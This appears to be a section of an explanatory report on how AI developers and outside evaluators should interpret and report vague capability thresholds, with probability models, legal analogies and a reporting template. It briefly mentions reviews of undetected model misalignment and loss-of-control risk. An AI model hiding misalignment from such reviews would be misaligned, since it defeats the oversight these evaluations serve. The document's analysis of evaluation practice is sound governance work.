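Permission to go either way is risky when one party gains from a particular answer. Suppose a developer releases a series of models, with success rates rising from 16% to 39%, and calls none of them significant. Each verdict may be permissible, and critics could not accuse the developer of misusing "significant" until the rate reached 40%. Shapiro's rule about retraction gives some protection, because if the developer called the 30% model significant, it would have to take back its verdict on the 29% model. But it might already have released that model without safeguards.

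### Arguing about what the word should cover

Nadia and Paul may really be arguing about how to use "significant". In a 2013 paper on disagreement, David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation, in which people use a word to recommend a way of using it. One of their examples is an argument among sports fans about whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was a great athlete. Both sides can know everything about the horse and its races and still disagree about whether "athlete" should cover horses. They care because calling someone an athlete is a form of praise.

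For Nadia and Paul, the word determines whether the developer must add safeguards. Nadia might argue that 15 more successful novices in every hundred are enough to justify the safeguards, and Paul might argue that they aren't. This explains how they can disagree while accepting all the same facts, and why the dispute still matters to them after they discover that they draw the line in different places.

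Critics say that people in such arguments think they are describing something, not recommending how to use a word. Plunkett and Sundell can answer that speakers often communicate more than their words literally mean, even if they can't explain how. MacFarlane (2020) similarly argues in *Indeterminacy as Indecision* that people hesitate over a borderline case because they are undecided about where to draw a line, not because they don't know where it lies.

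The account raises the question of who has authority to set the threshold in a safety framework. The developer adopted its threshold before the trial, and the evaluators' job was to apply it. If Nadia is recommending a stricter threshold, or Paul a looser one, they should tell the developer.

They could also agree to call the case borderline. *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus* (Crosscombe and Lawry, 2016) simulated 100 agents that met in pairs and combined their opinions. If one agent accepted a statement and the other rejected it, both switched to "borderline". If only one thought the case borderline, it adopted the other's opinion. When the rules let agents combine their opinions despite many conflicts, nearly all the borderline opinions disappeared and the agents came to share one set of beliefs. A panel of evaluators who followed this procedure might reach a unanimous verdict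 about Nadia and Paul's model without learning anything new about it.

### Three theories of vagueness in AI safety

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) applied theories of vagueness to AI two years before any developer published a safety framework. They linked each of three theories to a way of handling disputes about whether a system is safe or fair.

| Theory | What determines how many grains make a heap | Way of handling disputes about AI |
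|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | A fact that people may not know | Learn people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Nothing, even if we knew everything about the universe | Let people refuse a system |
| Semantic indeterminism | Agreement within a community | Aim for fair outcomes across groups |

Dobbe and colleagues think that each approach is incomplete. An engineer who learns people's preferences may miss those that never show in their behaviour. People who refuse a system have not yet said what would be better. A fairness measure may hide differences in what groups mean by "fair". Dobbe and colleagues conclude that no mathematical method can settle what counts as safe. They argue that developers should give the people affected a way to object throughout a system's design and use, and should keep open the option of not building it.

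Dobbe and colleagues describe an epistemicist who thinks more information may reveal where a boundary is, whereas Williamson tries to explain why nobody can find it. Their criticism therefore applies better to someone who mistakes a borderline case for one that more measurement would settle. The link between epistemicism and learning preferences is also loose, because a person could believe in a sharp cutoff for "heap" and still think that some values cannot be ranked against each other.

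They also use "vagueness" broadly, to mean any lack of agreed categories for deciding whether a system is safe. This includes value conflicts and words with several meanings. In one of their examples, Persians, Romans and Greeks each confidently use their own cutoff for "heap". If those cutoffs are exact, the word is ambiguous between communities but not vague within any of them.

But Dobbe and colleagues distinguish unknown facts, which someone could learn, from missing standards, which people have to supply. The distinction fits Nadia and Paul well, because the enormous trial has already provided the relevant facts. If the standard is missing, two evaluators have no special claim to supply it, and the people a weapon might harm have some claim to be heard.

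### Judges who must answer yes or no

Courts often apply vague words, and a judge usually cannot end a case by calling it borderline. Under a British law of 1994, the police can break up certain night-time gatherings if the loud music is likely to cause "serious distress" to people living nearby. Timothy Endicott, in *Vagueness in Law* (2000), imagines a million rave organisers, each playing music slightly more quietly than the one before. The law clearly covers the loudest rave and clearly doesn't cover the quietest. Unless the courts treat all million alike, they must at some point rule against one organiser and in favour of the next, although no neighbour could hear the difference.

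Endicott concludes that the law sometimes leaves the answer open and that judges must decide anyway. He doesn't think this is a failure of the rule of law, because judges also have a duty to resolve disputes.

Ronald Dworkin thought that judges could usually discover a right answer, even in hard cases. He imagined a statute that made "sacrilegious" contracts invalid, and a dispute over a contract signed on a Sunday. He argued that the law may be settled even if "sacrilegious" is vague, because lawyers also have principles for interpreting statutes. For instance, they might limit a vague word to its clear cases. Otherwise, they should look for the reading that best fits and justifies the rest of the law. Endicott can reply that these principles contain vague words too, including "clear" and "best".

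Sorensen, who defends epistemicism, argued in a 2001 paper that vagueness has no function in law. He distinguishes cases that are borderline only relative to some method, which a better method could settle, from absolute borderline cases, which no method could settle. An absolute borderline case has a right answer, but a judge is no better able to find it than anyone else. A judge who announces an answer as though she had found it is claiming knowledge she doesn't have. Supporters of vague laws say vagueness lets judges adapt to circumstances the legislature didn't foresee. Sorensen would reply that a general word can do this without being vague. For example, a law about "animals" covers species the legislature has never heard of.

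Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 required safeguards unless the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. This resembles Dworkin's principle of interpretation, but with the opposite default. Nadia and Paul could follow such a rule without resolving their argument, because neither thinks 25% is clearly too low. But they would face a new borderline case at around 15%, where people might disagree about what counts as far enough below.

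A developer has more freedom than a judge because it writes the rule, applies it to itself and can rewrite it later. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) notes that institutions usually settle open terms through recognisable procedures, with identifiable authors and reasons that others can trace, contest and appeal, whereas AI models tend to pick one meaning without any such procedure. Developers' frameworks fall between the two. Anthropic publishes its reasoning and names the officer who interprets its policy, but its critics have no court to appeal to.

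### What an evaluator would do differently

None of these theories gives Nadia and Paul a reason to run another trial. Most of them also require anyone who counts 25% as significant to count 27% as significant. They differ more when a threshold has several vague conditions, as Anthropic's threshold for untrustworthy AI systems does. Suppose that, for each of its four conditions, an evaluator believes to degree 0.6 that a model meets it. Suppose also that her doubts come only from vagueness and that the conditions are independent. If she should multiply her degrees of belief, as epistemicists and Edgington think, she should believe to degree 0.13 that the model meets all four. On Schiffer's original rule, the figure stays at 0.6. An evaluator who reported a crossing whenever the figure was above 0.5 would report one under Schiffer's rule but not under the multiplication rule.

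The theories also differ over what a developer has done wrong if it announces that the 25% model is below the threshold. An epistemicist would say that the announcement might be false, but that no regulator could show this. A supervaluationist would say that it is neither true nor false, so it would break a law requiring companies to say only what is true, but not a law against false statements. Wright might say that the developer was entitled to its verdict. A regulator could avoid the question by requiring the developer to publish the 25% figure.

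Nadia and Paul's reasons also play different roles in the two accounts. Suppose Nadia argues that wrongly judging the help "not significant" could lead to thousands of deaths. Sorensen would accept this as a reason to add safeguards, but not as evidence that the help is significant. Plunkett and Sundell would treat it as the kind of reason that should influence what "significant" covers. A developer could add the safeguards on either view, but on Plunkett and Sundell's it should record that it chose what the word covers and explain why.

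A developer should also involve people other than technical experts in the decision. Experts in laboratory work and statistics could reasonably decide alone if there were a cutoff they could find. The arguments made both by Endicott and by Dobbe and colleagues give a developer reason to include others, because an expert in virology has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should bear. An epistemicist can agree, since she also thinks that the experts cannot find the cutoff.

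## How evaluators should report a verdict near the line

A developer must either add safeguards or leave them off, but it can report more than that choice. In 2025 and 2026, developers and evaluators reported on borderline models in five main ways. They gave a plain yes or no, wrote that they could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, treated the threshold as crossed, indicated how probable a crossing was, or published a measured range.

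### Five ways to word a verdict

Readers of a yes-or-no verdict know which rules now apply and can hold the developer to it. OpenAI gave such a verdict in September when it wrote that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, and Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met in November. But readers cannot tell from a bare yes how close the case was. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say in its filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. An investor could not tell whether the company expected progress at 2.1 times the baseline pace or at four times. In the same amendment, Anthropic deleted a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, even though the new verdict rested on future models.

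OpenAI wrote in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and Anthropic took much the same position on Claude Opus 4. Such a statement warns readers that the evidence no longer shows the model is below the threshold. But an evaluator could make it whether they put the chance of a crossing at 3% or 90%, and a developer could make it without having run any tests. Readers also need to know whether the evaluator is unsure because the model is highly capable or because the test is weak.

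The phrase "cannot rule out" is at least plainly about the evidence. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that developers often write about a test result as if it were the model's ability. They correct the companies' sentences by adding words in braces, changing models "reaching" a dangerous level to models "{assessed as} reaching" it. They call it a dangerous mistake to treat a test result as the most a model can do.

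When a developer treats a threshold as crossed, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic did for Mythos 5 on known weapons, readers learn what it will do but not what it believes. The wording can also affect what the developer is required to do. Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the company "concludes" that a model crosses the automated-research threshold. On a literal reading, a company that only treated the threshold as crossed could add every planned safeguard without having to get the outside review.

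Developers rarely give probabilities as numbers. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, for example, calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training processes it used produced unknown, pervasive misalignment. One reader may take "somewhat unlikely" to mean 40% and another 15%.

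METR also used a word rather than a number when it called it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the automated-research threshold. Zinner notes that METR added a more informative statement that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. The two statements are compatible, and together they suggest a chance of perhaps 10% to 50%. Someone who read only "plausible" might have guessed 70%. A number would have prevented that, but a number alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Evaluators might arrive at 45% from a precise measurement very close to the line or from hardly any evidence.

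A measured range lets readers apply the threshold themselves. METR published one in its study of Anthropic's acceleration, and Cotra used it to reach a verdict that METR had not given. But ranges can be lost or mislabelled when others report them. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reduced METR's finding to development "twice as quickly as last year", although METR's baseline began in early 2024 and its figure came with a wide range. Mowshowitz kept the range, about 1.3 to 3, but called it a confidence interval, which makes it easy to confuse with the narrower interval that METR calculated from benchmark scores.

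Sometimes evaluators can give only one end of a range. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it in half its attempts. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what METR could measure. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR gives no precise estimates above that level. A single figure would be easier to quote than "at least 16 hours", but it would suggest a precision that the tests lack.

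A range is of little use unless the evaluator also states how she interprets the threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that member companies describe the help that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and measure it against different baselines. Suppose 40% of novices complete a laboratory exercise with a model, 10% with the tools of 2021 and 30% with the tools available today. The model multiplies the success rate by four against the 2021 baseline and by about 1.3 against today's. The Forum sees a case for fixing the baseline year, since otherwise a model's apparent effect may shrink as everyone's tools improve, even while the absolute danger grows. But it also worries that a fixed year will become outdated.

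### What a better measurement can change

METR derived a pace of 1.97 times the baseline from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Suppose the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.25 (an invented figure), so the true pace could easily be 1.8 or 2.2. If the cutoff is exactly 2, the chance that the true pace exceeds it is about 45%.

Now suppose the cutoff is uncertain too, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. It can be uncertain even though "double" is clear, because the vague word "significant" affects which years count towards Anthropic's baseline. If the years that count show an eightfold yearly gain, a doubling is 2 on this scale. If a later stretch with a tenfold gain also counts, the same requirement becomes about 2.2.

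With a measurement *m*, a central cutoff *c*, and standard deviations *s* for the measurement and *t* for the cutoff, the chance of a crossing is:

*P* = Φ((*m* − *c*) / √(*s*² + *t*²))

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value, and *t* is zero if the cutoff is exact. The table shows what happens if evaluators then cut their measurement error to a fifth.

| Standard deviation of the measurement (invented) | Chance of a crossing, cutoff exactly 2 | Chance of a crossing, cutoff 2 ± 0.3 |
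|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 27% | 46% |

Better measurement lowers the chance against an exact cutoff by 18 percentage points, but it barely changes the chance against an uncertain one, which would be 46% even with perfect measurement. If an evaluator reported only "about 46%", her readers wouldn't know whether to pay for more tests or ask the developer what cutoff it meant. She should therefore report uncertainty about the measurement separately from uncertainty about the cutoff.

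An epistemicist can accept the calculation with the uncertain cutoff, though not everyone can. She thinks there is a hidden cutoff, and the spread of 0.3 describes her ignorance of it. She may struggle to justify 0.3 over 0.1 or 0.5, since nobody knows how usage fixes the cutoff. Lassiter, who treats vagueness as a matter of ordinary probability, can also accept the calculation.

Supervaluationists can do the same arithmetic but must interpret it differently. For them, the spread covers the acceptable ways of making the threshold exact. If the measurement were perfect, 46% would be the weighted share of those ways on which the model has crossed, which Iacona and Iaquinto would call a degree of truth. With an imperfect measurement, the figure is an average degree of truth over the possible measurements. Schiffer would object to combining doubt about a vague word with ordinary doubt as if they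 were the same kind. On MacFarlane's view, or Plunkett and Sundell's, the developer has not yet decided what to count, and it makes little sense for the developer to estimate the result of its own decision when it could simply decide.

Evaluators can avoid this argument and still report the vagueness by giving the chance of a crossing for several exact cutoffs within the reasonable range. With the larger measurement error, the chance is 75% for a cutoff of 1.8, 45% for 2, and 18% for 2.2. With the smaller error, the chances for the same cutoffs are nearly 100%, 27%, and nearly zero. Readers can then see, without needing a theory of vagueness, that the verdict depends almost entirely on the choice of cutoff once the measurement error is small.

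### When to add safeguards

A developer with a probability still needs a rule for acting on it. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed, *N* the cost of needless safeguards and *M* the cost of missing ones. If the developer adds safeguards, it wastes *N* with probability 1 − *p*. If it leaves them off, it incurs *M* with probability *p*. Adding them is better on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, which means:

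*p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*)

If missing safeguards would do nine times as much harm as needless ones, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 10%. Every figure in the table is well above that, so the developer should add them at 1.97 whichever theory of vagueness is right.

The theories can still lead to different actions further from the line. Suppose evaluators measure a pace of 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A crossing is practically impossible if the cutoff is exactly 2, but its chance is about 16% with the uncertain cutoff, so an epistemicist who followed the rule would add the safeguards.

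Disagreements about standards of proof are easier to discuss as disagreements about how bad each kind of error would be. An evaluator who wants safeguards at a 20% chance of a crossing is treating a missed crossing as four times as bad as a false alarm, while one who waits for 50% is treating them as equally bad. The developer bears most of the burden of needless safeguards, through delays and refused customers, but the public would bear most of the harm from missing ones. Suppose a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which justifies safeguards at 10%. If the developer bore the whole burden of a false alarm but only a ninth of the harm from a missed crossing, and considered only its own losses, it would wait for 50%.

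The rule unrealistically assumes that the danger begins at the cutoff. A model that speeds up progress by a factor of 1.99 is hardly safer than one that speeds it up by 2.01. A developer could instead estimate how much harm the safeguards would prevent at each possible level of ability, and adopt the safeguards if the average exceeds their cost. This would not require a cutoff, hidden or otherwise. But regulators and customers would find such a calculation much harder to check than a threshold.

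Less burdensome precautions should start at a lower probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If the burden of extra monitoring is 0.1 and the harm from lacking it when it was needed would be 3 on the same scale, the developer should begin monitoring once that probability is above about 3%. OpenAI did something similar when it required extra monitoring of Astra before reaching its final verdict.

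### Early-warning lines as margins for error

An early-warning line is a test level that a developer sets below the capability threshold so that a model reaches it first. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind runs tests with an "alert threshold", which is meant to show that a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, the company reported that the Pro model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level. It responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Readers learned more from this than they would have from "not crossed" alone, because they could see that the model was close.

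Several companies in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison have tiers that call for action well before the risk becomes intolerable. Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

The early-warning line works like the margin for error in Williamson's stadium example: a developer can know that a model is below a threshold only if it is comfortably below. The developer also has to allow for growth between tests. Suppose the pace of progress rises by 0.1 between tests, the standard deviation of the measurement is again 0.25, and the developer wants at most about a 5% chance of having passed the threshold of 2 unnoticed. The developer should subtract 0.41 from 2 for measurement error and 0.1 for growth, which puts the early-warning line at about 1.5. With a standard deviation of 0.05,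 the line could be at about 1.8.

Testers may also find better ways to use a model after its release. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a safety case that leaves a margin for this. A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for some additional training. Once a model has used up that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

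Borderline cases remain even if a developer sets an early-warning line or acts whenever it "cannot rule out" a crossing. Nobody can reduce the chance of a crossing to zero, so ruling it out must mean showing that the chance is small enough. If small enough means 5%, and the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.25, the developer can rule out a pace of 2 or more when it measures less than 1.59. If it means 1%, the measurement has to be below 1.42. A measurement of 1.5 would meet the 5% standard but not the 1% standard.

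Choosing 5% in advance settles that question, but evaluators seldom know their own measurement error exactly. If the standard deviation might be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3, the highest measurement at which they can rule out a crossing might be anywhere from 1.67 to 1.51. "Cannot rule out" therefore has borderline cases, much as "clearly tall" does. But these cases are lower on the scale, where a model is probably below the threshold, so a mistake about one is less likely to be disastrous.

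### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from models it uses internally. It must describe and justify any redactions in what it publishes, as far as it safely can.

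The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. Those figures are exact, but the risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and both words are vague. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and each violation can cost up to a million dollars. The law exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably cover most honest verdicts on a borderline model. Near a threshold, a developer is more likely to mislead by leaving out its doubts than by stating something false.

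The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what models can do, and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for the limits of their assessments, including weak elicitation, and for later gains in ability. Before releasing a model, they send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why they consider the risks acceptable. The report must describe the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

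A developer can comply with both without publishing a probability. The EU code comes closer to requiring a useful report on a borderline case, because a company cannot describe its safety margin without discussing how wrong it might be. But the full report goes to officials, and the public may see only a summary. METR's reference guide for laboratory staff also covers laws in New York and Illinois, so a developer may soon be explaining the same verdict to several authorities.

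### A short template

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and want developers to state how confident they are in each claim. A report on a single threshold can be much shorter. Here is one for an invented model, using the figures from the worked example:

1. **Model and date.** Model Q, including versions in use only inside the company, as of 1 March.
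2. **Threshold and reading.** Progress at least twice as fast as the baseline. The baseline is an eightfold yearly gain, from the last years before AI gave researchers significant help.
3. **Measurement.** 1.97 times the baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.25. This covers errors in test scores but not the choice of tests.
4. **Chance of a crossing.** 45% on the stated reading. 18% if a later period with a tenfold gain also counts towards the baseline.
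5. **Action.** Safeguards added, because the chance exceeds the 10% set in last year's policy.
6. **Next review.** In three months, or sooner if new training or tools make the model noticeably better.
7. **Dissent.** Two of nine evaluators put the chance below 10%.
8. **Control and redactions.** The developer could remove confidential material but could not block publication. It removed one set of internal forecasts, and the 45% does not depend on them.

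METR's approach to risk assessment, published on 14 October 2026, gives it the right to disclose whether a developer has redacted anything and whether any findings depend significantly on the missing material. In its study of acceleration at Anthropic, METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This let readers see which conclusions relied on redacted evidence they couldn't check.

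Evaluators also change their reports, sometimes after the developer has replied. After reviewing Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended that readers start with the original. If evaluators did the same with threshold verdicts, readers could see whether a verdict changed because of new evidence or a new interpretation of the same evidence.

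### Delay, coordination and self-assessment

A developer allowed to report a 30% chance that its model has crossed the threshold may use that figure as an excuse to wait for better evidence. Setting in advance the probability that triggers action removes most of this temptation, since 30% is then either above the trigger or not. But the developer could still understate the probability. If the trigger is 10% and its evaluators privately believe 12%, it could report 9%, and hardly anyone outside could prove that the report was dishonest.

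A record of past estimates would help somewhat. If a developer had said 9% in 20 unrelated cases and its estimates were sound, the chance of six or more crossings would be less than 1%. However, a developer might take years to give 20 verdicts, and nobody can count the crossings of a vague threshold. Forecasts of something measurable, such as next year's pace of progress, would be easier to score.

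Evaluators can slant yes-or-no verdicts too, and the slant is harder to detect. Collman and colleagues suspect that developers avoid numbers because honest ones would alarm investors and policymakers. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. They think a developer should give a number even if it is a guess, and then revise it. That seems right for an internal decision, but the public can mistake a precise guess for a measurement, which is a reason to publish the method and the spread with it.

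A better argument for simple verdicts is that they help people coordinate. Staff, rival companies and regulators can all act on "crossed", whereas each might respond differently to a 45% probability that the threshold has been crossed. This is a good reason for the developer to announce a definite action, but it can still publish the probability behind that action. Simple verdicts also do little for coordination if every company interprets the threshold differently. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the subjectivity of "significant" may make it hard to compare results across organisations. If one company measures a model's help against the tools of 2021 and another measures it against today's, their verdicts of "not crossed" mean different things.

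No wording can solve the problem that developers judge their own models. A developer could choose the tests, the baseline and the costs to suit itself and still fill in every line of the template. Critics of safety cases in other industries similarly complain that a well-organised argument can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence of how well safety cases work.

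Outside evaluators reduce the problem, but how much depends on the terms they work under. In their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, though it did neither, and that they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has since begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR will publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for any of this work. It still depends on developers for access.

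Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers need to trust only their honesty and not their judgement. She thinks companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that producing more evidence should come before auditing. Her argument supports reporting measured ranges rather than verdicts. It also shows the harm redactions do, since a reader who can't see the evidence has to rely on the evaluator's opinion.

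Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers in a full review must say whether any redactions are material to their disagreements with the company. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of its board, must approve them. Anthropic still makes the final decision on the assessment. It says in the policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whether each one's case for safety is good enough.
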